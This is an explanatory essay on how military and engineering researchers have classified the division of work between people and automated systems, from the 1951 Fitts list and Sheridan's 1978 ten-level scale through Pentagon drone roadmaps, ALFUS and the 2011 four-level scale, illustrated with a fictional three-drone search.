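# From levels of automation to cognitive echelons in military human-machine design

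## How work is divided between people and machines: the basic terms

Anyone who designs a drone or a missile battery has to decide which parts of the work a person does and which a computer does. From the late 1970s, engineers often described this division as a point on a scale from full human control to full computer control. Military planners later used such scales to set targets for what to build next. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop doing this. It was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force had reviewed many of the studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had paid for, and judged them of little help to designers. It wanted designers to ask which cognitive functions, such as planning a route or noticing that a plan no longer fits, a person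 or a computer should perform at each layer of command and in each phase of a mission. The advice was not binding, and the document opens with a notice that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's official position.

Another line of work classifies tasks by the kind of thinking they demand. In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished between behaviour based on practised skill, on stored rules and on knowledge. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine* (2014), the engineer Cummings used Rasmussen's division to ask which tasks computers could take over. Rasmussen's tiers describe how a person thinks, not their place in a chain of command, as the Board's tiers do. A mission commander may be following a checklist while a drone operator works on a problem that no checklist covers. People often confuse the two schemes because both have three tiers and concern cognition.

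### Five terms

Automation means a machine carrying out a function that a person could otherwise perform. For example, according to Cummings, computers on military and commercial planes have handled landings for years, more precisely and smoothly than pilots do. The term applies to individual functions, so an aircraft that lands itself may still need a person to point its camera and decide what the picture shows.

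Autonomy is the more troublesome term because in ordinary speech it suggests independence. The Defense Science Board used it for a capability that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing. For working purposes, its task force counted any capability delegated to a machine as autonomous. For example, a drone that flies back to base after losing its radio link is following a response that its designers chose and set limits on beforehand, even though it looks like a decision from outside.

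By that definition, nearly all automation aboard a drone is also autonomy, and the task force did not try to draw a sharper line. It compared a planning program, which may produce better routes than any human planner without seeming to take the initiative, with a health-management program that reroutes signals, which takes limited initiative but may find a solution that is far from optimal. The task force saw no reason to call only one of them autonomous. Its definition adds delegation to the idea of automation, meaning that people hand over a function within limits and continue to supervise it.

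Function allocation is deciding which functions go to people, which go to machines and which they share. For example, an air attack on a ground target involves finding the target, identifying it, choosing a weapon and releasing it. A designer can give all four functions to the computer, leave the release to the pilot, or have the computer propose an identification for the pilot to confirm.

In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors a computer that carries out the task. A drone operator might enter waypoints, which software turns into a flight path and movements of the control surfaces. The operator watches position, fuel and sensors, and steps in when something looks wrong. Part of the attraction is that one person might supervise several aircraft at once. The Defense Science Board expected tighter budgets to make such manpower savings an important benefit.

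An echelon is a layer of command. The Board's task force used three: the vehicle operator, who handles a vehicle and its sensors; the section or team leader, who makes and revises plans and coordinates several vehicles; and the mission commander, who assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. Computers can take on work at any echelon. In 2012 most of the automation was at the lowest echelon, while commanders and their staffs still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

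### The Fitts list and the substitution objection

The best-known method of function allocation is older than any of the scales. In the summer of 1950, a working group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University began planning research for a new American air traffic control system. To form a general view of which tasks controllers and pilots should keep, they compared people with the machines of the day. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) judged that people had the advantage in detection, perception, improvisation, long-term storage, induction and memory, and that machines had the advantage in speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once. Engineers still call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

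The entries were based on specific observations about people. A human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. People recognise their own car from any angle, however dusty it is. An experienced controller who meets a new kind of emergency can draw on cases that partly resemble it. But a person needs more than a tenth of a second, and usually longer, just to begin moving a control in response to a signal. People get bored with repetition. They also have trouble clearing their short-term memory completely before the next job, which a machine does easily.

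Read literally, the list implies that a designer should assign each function to whichever party performs it better, but Fitts and colleagues were more cautious. They noted that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and their caution was justified. For instance, they wrote that no one had built a machine that reasons inductively, from masses of data to a general principle, and machine learning has since made that entry hard to defend. They also sketched four possible divisions of labour for the future system: fully automatic control; automatic control with a human monitor; semi-automatic control, in which people perform the critical functions; and control by people with better displays and computers to help them. These form a graded series of the kind engineers would later number, although Fitts and colleagues offered it only to illustrate the range.

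According to Cummings, the list has kept its appeal because engineers learn to remove disturbance and variability from a system, and many control engineers regard the human operator as one more disturbance. A table of relative strengths seems to show them where to remove the operator.

Dekker and Woods (2002) criticised that use of the list in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. They argued that automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. In their view, any method of deciding "who does what" misses this because it treats people and machines as interchangeable parts, as if the stronger could replace the weaker without changing the rest of the system. Suppose a designer gives landing to the computer because the computer lands better. The pilot now has to learn how the landing software behaves, watch it on every approach, recognise when it is going wrong,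 and be ready to land by hand after months of hardly doing so. None of this work existed when the designer compared pilot and computer, so the designer could not have included it in the comparison.

Dekker and Woods wanted to replace the allocation question with "How do we make them get along together?" Christoffersen and Woods (2002) gave a partial answer the same year in *How to make automated systems team players*, which named two properties that designers have to build in from the start. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need. For example, a drone operator might see that the aircraft is about to abandon its search leg and hold it there without rewriting the whole flight plan.

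The objection seriously weakens the idea that a designer can read an allocation off a table. It is less effective against the question the table was meant to answer, because someone still has to decide whether software lands the aircraft, however well the display is designed. The Defense Science Board seems to have drawn on both positions. Its task force cited Woods's work and insisted on looking at people and computers as a joint system, but it first asked designers to allocate cognitive functions explicitly between them. Unlike the table's allocation, this one could differ between echelons, shift during a mission, and leave some functions shared.

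### What automation costs the people who remain

Fitts and colleagues foresaw part of this trouble. They urged great caution about assuming that people can watch a complex automatic machine and take over if it breaks down, because long periods with little to do make people inattentive and bored, and sometimes put them to sleep. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead, for example by stopping a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with people directing traffic and mainly automatic equipment watching for collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, wrote in the foreword that readers might dispute so low a view of human monitors, and that experiments could decide the matter. Experiments on sustained attention have largely supported Fitts and colleagues. Cummings summarises the research as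 showing that people find it very difficult to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

Besides inattention, researchers describe a loss of situation awareness, meaning that a person no longer keeps track of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Someone who controls a system by hand gains much of this awareness from the work itself, but a supervisor has to make a separate effort to keep it. The 1951 group wrote that an air traffic controller cannot act intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it.

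A complacent operator stops checking a machine because it has been right so far, and can do this as easily when rested and alert as when tired. The Defense Science Board listed both over-trust in what operators delegate to unmanned vehicles and unjustified mistrust as sources of surprises. Operators who distrust sound automation leave it unused, so a designer cannot prevent complacency simply by making operators suspicious.

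Skills also fade under automation. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation, the first being that a more advanced control system makes the human contribution more crucial. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), she argued that supervisors need skill even to monitor, because an unskilled one would not know what to look for and would be useless if the automation failed. But people maintain a skill by using it, and automation has removed most of their opportunities to do so.

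These problems combine when a person has to take over. Cummings cites Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice caused the airspeed-sensing system to give the pilots false information. She says the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. This differs slightly from faded skill, because they may never have had that expertise. Cummings thinks that pilots become experts by dealing with many failures, and they encounter few when automation is reliable.

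In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had twelve pilots do three jobs at once in a flight simulator: follow a flight path, correct deviations on a panel of lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. In one condition, the pilots did everything by hand. In another, the computer found and identified each target and released the weapon. In a third, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the release. The pilots flew and monitored the panel manually throughout.

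Hancock expected fully automated targeting to leave pilots freest for their other two tasks. Both kinds of automation reduced errors in following the flight path compared with fully manual work. But pilots responded faster on the panel when they kept control of the weapon release than when the computer carried out the whole attack. Hancock concluded that pilots should retain the release on performance grounds alone, regardless of the ethics or politics. His explanation draws on earlier findings that automating a task turns it into an extra monitoring task.

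The study is small, and its volunteers came from local flight training and the local professional flying community, with flying time from just under 100 hours to 5,500. The automated trials lasted six minutes each, too short for much boredom or loss of skill to set in. Hancock also told the pilots that he would ask them afterwards how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, so that they could not ignore it. He therefore measured something closer to the burden of conscientious supervision than to the harm from neglect, and the two might well differ over a long shift. The result is not evidence against automation in general, since the pilots flew worst in the fully manual condition.

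### An example: three drones and a missile launcher

The following case is fictional, and it serves as a common example from here on.

Three reconnaissance drones are searching an area for a mobile missile launcher, which can move between sightings. Three people run the search. A vehicle operator directs the drones' movements and sensors and monitors their condition. A team leader has divided the area among the drones and is responsible for changing the plan if the search goes badly. A mission commander sets the priorities and follows the wider situation, in which the launcher is one of several concerns. Each person has software that can do some of the work.

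Halfway through the search, the data link to one of the drones fails. At about the same time, a report of a new target comes in.

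## The ten-level scale of automation, 1978 to 2000

The best-known scale of automation came out of research on underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person and a computer could together operate machines that search the seabed, recover objects and handle tools. A teleoperator is a vehicle with sensors and motors, and often a mechanical arm, that a person controls from a distance. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank worked at the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The US Navy's Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing a computer-assisted arm for a small submersible, and it named the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor of Sheridan's work on supervisory control.

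Their review is 188 pages long. Its official abstract lists eight subjects, including control hardware, programming languages and the performance of human operators, but does not mention the ten-level scale. The scale was a small part of a practical survey, which helps explain why its wording fits some later uses badly.

### Why undersea work needed a middle way

In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible was safer but expensive, because it needed a pressure hull and life support. Teleoperators avoided both problems, but they were clumsy. Their operators saw poorly in murky water and had to cope with signal delays, signal noise, and an arm that might point in a different direction from their own.

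Fixed automation could handle tasks that never varied, but many undersea jobs were different each time, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do them alone. Sheridan's group therefore proposed adding a modest amount of computing to the teleoperator and leaving the higher-level planning and decisions to a person. They expected computers to take over more functions in time and thought this would make greater demands on the remaining human functions.

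SUPERMAN, a system T. L. Brooks was building for his thesis at the laboratory, shows what they had in mind. To have it take a nut off a bolt, the operator moves the arm to the nut and presses a button to record the position. He then enters a short list of commands: grip with a set force, turn by 180 degrees, and pull along the bolt. If the arm meets more than a certain resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the computer eases the arm back, opens the jaws and starts again. If the resistance is lower, the nut is free, and the computer moves on to a second list of commands to put the nut in a box. The operator can take over at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

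The group distinguished between sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading it, where one hands the whole task to the other. The nut program is an example of trading. The operator decides every movement beforehand, and the computer only has to detect when the nut has come loose.

### The ten levels

The scale describes how a person and a computer can divide a decision and the action that follows. Most readers know a later version. Sheridan revised the wording in the 1980s, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019) gives a version adapted from a 2000 paper. The table paraphrases the 1978 text beside that version.

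| Level | 1978 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps to work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options down to a few |
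| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead |
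| 7 | The computer does the whole job and has to tell the person what it did | The computer acts, then has to inform the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The computer informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person | The computer informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person |

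Up to level 4, only the person can act. The computer may strongly influence the choice, particularly if it offers only one option. At level 5 the computer acts, but it needs the person's permission first.

If the operator has fallen asleep or is busy with another screen, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The operator formally has the final say at both levels, but at level 6 can use it only while paying attention. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, cautions that with this kind of arrangement, the operator may be unable to step in fast enough, and that stepping in may itself make the system unstable.

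At level 7 the person can no longer prevent the action and learns of it afterwards. Levels 8 and 9 give the computer no more power over the vehicle, but they reduce what the person is sure to learn. At level 9 the person may not know that there is anything to correct. In the 1978 version, level 10 also lets the computer decide whether the job should be done.

The two versions differ most at the ends and at level 6. The nut program sits close to level 1 in the 1978 version, because the operator works everything out and the computer carries it out. It has no obvious place near the bottom of the later version, where the computer gives no help. Sheridan and Verplank were writing about machines that people could hardly operate without a computer, whereas later authors wanted a scale that began with fully manual work. At level 6, the 1978 version's "plenty of time" requires the designer to leave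 the person long enough to react, while the later version's "limited time" might be two seconds. A system could therefore meet the later definition and fail the earlier one, so someone who cites level 6 as a safeguard should say which version they mean.

The scale also covers different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 are about who produces the options, levels 5 and 6 are about permission, and levels 7 to 9 are about reporting. These can vary independently. A designer could give a computer complete freedom to act while requiring it to report everything it does and explain the options it rejected, but none of the ten levels describes that combination.

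### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with part of this difficulty by dividing a task into four stages. The first is acquiring information, for example by turning a radar towards a suspected aircraft. The second is analysing that information, perhaps by predicting where the aircraft will be in ten minutes. The third is choosing what to do, and the fourth is doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so describing a system takes four settings instead of one number.

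An air traffic display might automatically collect aircraft positions and make sophisticated collision predictions, but leave the controller to choose a remedy and radio the order. This system would be near the bottom of the original scale because the computer offers no options and takes no action. The four-stage profile shows how much of the controller's picture of the traffic depends on the computer.

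The model came with a procedure for choosing the settings. As Mackeprang and colleagues describe it, designers repeat a series of steps to arrive at an upper and a lower limit on the automation of each function. They first choose a stage to automate and a provisional level, then consider how that level would affect the people involved. Parasuraman and his co-authors were concerned with mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the provisional level does badly on these, the designers change it and check again.

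A second group of criteria concerns the machine and the consequences of error, including reliability, safety and operating cost. Suppose a program plans new search routes for a drone. Testing might show that team leaders lose track of the search if the program replans without asking them, which would limit automation of the route choice to level 5. It might also show that planning by hand takes so long that the target escapes, which would require at least level 3 or 4. If the program also proposes a useless route one time in ten, the designers may lower the upper limit, or keep it and improve the display so that team leaders can spot bad routes.

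The procedure gives no rule for weighing a small loss of situation awareness against a large saving of time, so two competent teams could reach different limits from the same data. It is useful in practice because both teams would have to write down their reasons. It also puts the effects on people ahead of the machine's cost and reliability, so a designer who automates everything that the technology allows has skipped the first step of evaluating those effects.

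### Testing the levels in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the level of automation when a scale divides it into separate steps. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested intermediate levels because designers had usually assigned a task to either the person or the machine. Endsley and Kaber hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved enough to know what was going on.

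Endsley and Kaber drew up their own set of levels by varying who performed four functions, which were monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. These functions are close to the four stages of the 2000 model, but they separate generating options from selecting one and have no separate stage for analysis. Endsley and Kaber then had thirty people carry out a simulated control task at various levels, and made the automation fail several times.

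While the automation worked, people benefited most when the computer took over implementation. When the automation failed, people who had not been involved in implementation recovered less well. Automating selection lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

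The third finding does not fit a single scale on which more automation means better routine performance and worse recovery. Joint work on the options lies between the human and automated versions on that scale, but it produced worse results than either. The gain in situation awareness is also hard to reconcile with the expectation that people know less whenever the computer decides more. One possible explanation is that people who did not have to choose had more attention left for watching the situation.

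Both results support breaking a task into functions before assigning levels of automation. Hancock's experiment with pilots complicates this, because an arrangement can help the automated task but slow the person's remaining work. A short simulation with a handful of staged failures is also weak evidence of how an operator who sees one real failure a year will perform.

Because Endsley and Kaber had defined their levels by general functions, researchers could apply them to other kinds of machine. David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley applied them to a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear materials, work much closer to that of the mechanical arms of 1978. Later researchers tested the four-stage model more widely, with mixed results.

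### The three drones, by stage and level

The table below describes the search for the missile launcher just after the link failure and the report of a new target. Its software settings are invented, but none is unusual. The numbers for choosing and acting come from the later version of the ten-level scale. The first two stages are rated only "high" or "moderate" because the scale's wording does not suit them.

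| Task | Stage | What the software does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing the cameras of the two working drones | Acquiring information | Steers the cameras across the search area without asking | High |
| Recognising the launcher | Analysing information | Marks shapes that could be a launcher and leaves the vehicle operator to judge them | Moderate |
| Dividing the search area between two drones | Choosing | Proposes one new division and applies it if the team leader approves | Level 5 |
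| Flying the new routes | Acting | Flies the drones and reports each completed leg | Level 7 |
| Dealing with the lost link | Choosing and acting | Sends the drone home by a stored response and reports when contact returns | Level 7 |
| Responding to the new target | Choosing | Lists the available responses for the mission commander | Level 2 |

A single mission therefore has at least three numbered levels at the same moment. Calling it a "level 5 mission" because the four numbers average a little over 5 would be misleading, since that label suggests that a person approves each action before it happens, which is true of only one row. The steps between levels also vary in size, and the step from level 2 to level 3 is very different from the step from level 5 to level 6.

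Losing the link rules out levels 5 and 6, because at level 5 the aircraft needs a person's approval and at level 6 it must give a person the chance to object. The aircraft instead does what its designers decided months earlier, and the vehicle operator can only wait to learn the result. Before the failure, the same operator might have been approving every change of course. The radio failure therefore changes the level of automation without anyone in the chain of command choosing the change at the time.

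Miller worked through a similar case, in which an operator orders a drone to fly past a target and photograph it. He divided the order into launching an aircraft, flying it to the target, taking the picture and the steps afterwards, and pointed out that the operator could delegate a different degree of authority for each. For example, the software might need approval for its choice of aircraft, have full freedom over the route, and only make a recommendation about the photograph.

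He also identified two things that a level of authority leaves out. One is how large a task the person hands over. Software that asks the team leader to approve each waypoint is at level 5, and so is software that asks her to approve the plan for the entire search, although the second program makes far more decisions. Miller compared telling an assistant to get you to Los Angeles on Monday with telling the assistant which website to use and what kind of flight to book.

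The other omission is resources. The program that divides the search area may be limited to the team's own two drones, or it may be allowed to borrow an aircraft from another team. If it can borrow, its choices affect people who never see the request for approval. This matters for the new target because the mission commander may want one of the drones that the team leader has just assigned. Miller proposed describing every delegation by the size of the task, the resources that go with it and the authority over each. This is more precise than the four-stage profile but takes more work, because someone must first break the whole mission down into tasks.

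### The case for the scale

Critics have often attacked the scale for claims that it does not need to make. Nothing in the table makes a higher level better than a lower one, but Ben Shneiderman, in a text published by the STS Roundtable, argues that the scale implies full automation is the goal. He also argues that it covers only cases where more automation means less human control, which is a fair description of the ten steps. The goal of full automation is harder to attribute to Sheridan. In a piece published by HFES, the professional society for human factors researchers, he held that some combination of people and automatic machines works better than either alone. He also left the human supervisor with substantial work, which he divided into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

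The levels gave engineers, psychologists and military customers words for distinctions that ordinary language blurs. Two people may agree that a system is "semi-automatic" while one imagines a computer that waits for approval and the other imagines one that acts unless someone objects. Using the scale, they would quickly discover that they disagree. Dekker and Woods are right that a designer cannot tell from the choice of level how the work will change, but a team can hardly study that change without first specifying the arrangement.

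Defenders can also point to the scale's use in design. Mackeprang and colleagues wanted software to help people label the content of written ideas accurately and with little effort. They considered several approaches to dividing work between people and computers, including some that emphasise collaboration over allocation, and judged that only the 2000 framework gave designers clear guidance. They turned it into a seven-stage method. A team first finds where the aims of the person and the system conflict, then breaks that part of the work into tasks, decides how to measure success, and defines and compares several configurations. Their judgement comes from their own project in a low-risk setting, but the critics they surveyed had not given them a procedure to follow, despite years of publishing.

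The scale is most useful for specifying who has the final say. If a commander orders that a person must "remain in control" of weapons release from the drones, it is unclear whether the chance to veto a release is enough, or whether a report afterwards would be. An order that forbids anything above level 5 for the release settles both questions, and an inspector can check the software against it. The rule cannot ensure that the operator understands what is on the screen, and a complacent operator may approve everything, but it does prevent the drones from firing without approval, even if the operator does not respond.

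The scale works best for one decision at a time, which is how the 1978 table presents it. Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about how much weight others put on it. Shneiderman quotes him as writing in 2000 that the published descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Around that time, military planners were beginning to use levels as development targets for whole aircraft.

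## How military planners turned levels into development milestones, 2000 to 2011

The ten-level scale of 1978 described how a person and a computer could share one decision. In 2000, planners in a Pentagon initiative on fixed-wing aircraft wanted to measure how autonomous a whole aircraft was. The Air Force responded with the Autonomous Control Levels, which also run from 1 to 10 but otherwise have little in common with the 1978 scale.

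Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* quotes a team at the Air Force Research Laboratory explaining its approach in 2002. The team was designing algorithms to replace decisions made by pilots, so it looked for measures in research on human performance. It chose the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how pilots make decisions in combat. This approach treats the machine as a substitute for the pilot, an assumption that Dekker and Woods criticized the same year.

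### The Autonomous Control Levels

The labels below come from *UAV Roadmap 2002*, in which Pentagon planners looked about 25 years ahead. The right-hand column puts them in plain words.

| Level | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely guided | A person steers the aircraft from a distance |
| 2 | Real-time health and diagnosis | The aircraft monitors its own condition and identifies faults |
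| 3 | Adapt to failures and flight conditions | It compensates for a fault or for bad weather |
| 4 | Onboard route replan | It works out a new route for itself |
| 5 | Group coordination | Several aircraft coordinate their actions |
| 6 | Group tactical replan | The group revises its plan during the mission |
| 7 | Group tactical goals | The group finds its own way to a tactical goal |
| 8 | Distributed control | The aircraft share control among themselves |
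| 9 | Group strategic goals | The group works towards a broader goal |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms | A swarm runs its own operation |

An evaluator scores an aircraft by finding the highest level whose description it fits. The first four levels concern a single aircraft and the other six concern groups, so an aircraft that always flies alone cannot score above level 4, however capable its software is.

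The scale also leaves out who has the final say. In the search for the missile launcher, suppose the software that redivides the search area runs aboard the two working drones. It fits Autonomous Control Level 6 because it revises a group's plan. If the designers removed the need for the team leader's approval and had the software only report afterwards, it would move from level 5 to level 7 on the older scale, but its Autonomous Control Level would not change.

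The planners drew a chart with the levels up the side and the years from 1955 to 2025 along the bottom. They plotted aircraft already flying, such as the Pioneer and the Predator, alongside combat drones still in development, and labelled the result a trend. This turned a set of descriptive terms into a scale of progress, on which a level 6 aircraft is ahead of a level 3 aircraft even if the mission never calls for a group.

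The planners expected progress through the levels of autonomy to depend on faster processors. They assumed that processor speeds would double every 18 months, which would put terahertz chips on the market between 2015 and 2020. Ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz and have gained power in other ways. The assumption that autonomy would rise along a similar curve matters more than the missed forecast, because people would still have to decide who should approve a new search plan, however fast the chips were.

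The planners were more careful in the text beside the chart, where they said the services would probably need to adjust the level of autonomy to the rules of engagement, which differ between peacekeeping and full-scale battle. If so, the right level for a mission may well be lower than the highest the aircraft can reach.

### ALFUS: three scores instead of one

Other parts of the government had their own measures of autonomy. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited more than 20 military and civilian organisations to a workshop on the subject. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) set out what the group had agreed after 17 such workshops.

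ALFUS scores a system on three axes. Mission complexity covers time limits, precision, cooperation, rules of engagement and the presence of an adversary. Environmental complexity includes terrain, weather, radio interference and moving objects. Human independence is how much of the sensing, planning and acting the system does itself. Huang and colleagues justified the first two axes with the example of a washing machine, which needs no help during a wash cycle but is not highly autonomous.

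An evaluator starts with metrics such as the percentage of the mission that onboard processors plan and carry out, or the time people spend interacting with the system. The score for each axis is a weighted average of its metrics. Suppose a drone gets 8 out of 10 for onboard planning and 4 for interaction time. With equal weights, its score for human independence is 6. If planning counts three times as much as interaction time, the same drone scores 7.

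Huang and colleagues noted that a further average could combine the three axes into one number, but thought that this would probably oversimplify. They offered three reference points instead:

- At the bottom, a person controls the system remotely while it does simple tasks in a simple environment.
- In the middle, the system plans and carries out the tasks of a mission that an operator has specified, with about half the input coming from the operator.
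- At the top, it completes the most complex missions, adapts to the widest range of changes and needs no operator at all.

The framework gives planners a reason not to always aim for the highest level of autonomy. Huang and colleagues proposed that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do. A robot with modest scores may therefore be a good choice for a modest job, and autonomy beyond the requirement needs some other justification. The group also renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability", although the framework's title kept the old phrase.

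Measurement was the weak point. Huang and colleagues said it was an open issue how to measure the abilities that make a system independent of people. They also acknowledged that the axes overlap. A NIST briefing, for instance, listed independence from the operator's communications link as a metric of environmental difficulty, though it could equally count towards human independence. When the drone in the example loses its link and flies home, two careful evaluators could credit this to different axes.

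### PACT and the four levels of 2011

PACT, a British scheme, again grades authority, measured by how much permission the computer has. According to *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, its levels of authorisation run from 0, where the pilot has full authority, to 5. A very capable aircraft could therefore fly at level 0 if its pilot delegated nothing. The Autonomous Control Levels would give that aircraft the same score whatever the pilot chose.

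The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) used a shorter, four-level scale, which the department described as the most commonly referenced. The table paraphrases the levels.

| Level | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human operated | A person makes all decisions. The system may provide information in response to what it senses |
| 2 | Human delegated | The system performs many functions by itself, such as engine control, once a person has switched them on |
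| 3 | Human supervised | The system performs a wide variety of activities under top-level direction. Person and system can both start an action, but the system only within its current tasks |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | The system turns goals from people into tasks and performs them without human interaction. A person can step in or change the goals, perhaps after a significant delay |

These levels are closer to the 1978 scale than to the Air Force's, because they describe what the person does. They are also coarser, since level 3 could arguably include both a program that proposes each action and waits for approval and one that acts unless somebody objects. An order limiting a weapon to level 3 would therefore not specify whether the weapon must wait for approval, which is what matters most to the operator.

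The department applied the levels to each function of a weapon separately, so the same armed drone might be at level 2 while holding its course and at level 1 when it fires. It placed armed drones at level 1 "for engagement decisions" because a person decided both whether to use force and which target to attack. It added that the United States had for decades operated defences for crewed ships and installations with modes at level 3.

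*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a test station for supervising several drones. The station's developers defined separate sets of levels for allocating work, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. Military researchers therefore knew how to apply levels to individual tasks without scoring a whole vehicle.

But the 2011 roadmap also contains a section titled "Transcending to Higher Levels of Autonomy", and the department wrote that unmanned systems had to become highly autonomous to realise their full potential. It warned that people might stop paying attention to matters with lethal consequences, and that autonomous systems might cope badly with surprises such as a cloud of volcanic ash. It also borrowed the design researcher Donald Norman's observation that automated assistance changes the nature of a task, which is largely the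 substitution objection. It wanted the level of autonomy to change with the operator's workload as well. The department still kept the ladder of levels, because it treated the warnings as conditions for moving up safely.

### One helicopter on two scales

*Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), a survey for the research organisation MITRE, described a real flight in enough detail to score it. In November 2012, a Black Hawk helicopter flew for two hours through rugged country near San Jose at about 200 feet. With limited human intervention, it scanned the ground with a laser range-finder, avoided obstacles, kept its height, looked for places to land and eventually chose a forest clearing.

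This flight reaches at least level 3 on the department's four-level scale, because the helicopter started actions in response to what it sensed, within a task that people had given it. Someone who considers the human intervention negligible could argue for level 4.

The helicopter reaches level 4 at most on the Autonomous Control Levels. It chose its own way around obstacles, which roughly fits onboard route replanning, but it had no group to coordinate with. The chart has no rule for rating an aircraft that meets one level but not all the levels below it. Nothing in the description shows that the helicopter could diagnose its own faults (level 2) or compensate for them (level 3), so a strict evaluator might rate it at level 1.

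The two scales disagree because they measure different things. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* separates three dimensions that people tend to lump together as autonomy: the command relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it makes. The four levels mostly follow the command relationship, and the Air Force's levels follow the machine's complexity. Neither scale captures the type of decision, though choosing a clearing is very different from choosing a target.

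ALFUS would describe the flight better. The helicopter would score high on human independence and fairly high on environmental complexity, but lower on mission complexity, because it faced no enemy and had no partner to coordinate with. A programme manager could at least use those three scores to decide what to test next. Getting the scores takes far more work than picking a row from a table, which may be why short scales stayed popular.

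### Why planners wanted levels

The most pressing reason was staffing. Unmanned aircraft still need crews on the ground, and fleets were growing fast. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, puts the Pentagon's inventory of unmanned aircraft at 163 in 2003 and close to 11,000 in 2013. The Air Force aimed to keep 65 combat air patrols going around the clock and estimated that this required 1,750 pilots, or about 27 per patrol, at a time when budgets were limiting the number of posts. Grabowski and Rajkowski add that a single Predator needed four operators on constant watch. The services had expected unmanned aircraft to reduce the load on their people, but at first the load increased.

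The department hoped that higher levels of autonomy would reduce staffing needs, a goal that was easy to put into a budget request. But the levels contain no staffing figures. A drone that plans its own route may free its pilot to supervise a second aircraft, or it may still need one person to watch it constantly because nobody trusts the route. The department also hoped that greater autonomy would speed up decisions and reduce its dependence on fast, permanent data links. Like staffing savings, these benefits depend on which function the computer takes over.

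Contracts also created a need for testable definitions of autonomy. A contractor cannot build "a more autonomous vehicle", and a tester cannot fail one, until somebody defines the phrase. NIST's group brought in the Army's Future Combat System, a large modernisation programme, because it included the Pentagon's biggest planned family of robots and its engineers were at the stage of writing requirements. NIST lost this customer for ALFUS when the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, but the need for testable wording remained.

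Planners also wanted to compare programmes. In *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, Huang, Messina and colleagues complained that there were no commonly accepted terms or measures for how autonomous a robot was, and wanted some that would serve many audiences. A general and a software engineer need different amounts of detail, and a single number appeals to the general. But the Autonomous Control Levels suit aircraft best, and each programme can adapt ALFUS to its own needs. Unless two programmes choose the same metrics and weights, scores of 7 and 6 do not show which robot is more capable.

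The levels also had a public use. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the Pentagon meant its unmanned aircraft roadmaps to guide research and procurement choices decades ahead. The 2011 edition was also meant to help companies decide where to spend their research money. A firm that saw swarms at the top of an official chart could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon would want to buy them. Officials could point to a rising line as a sign of progress.

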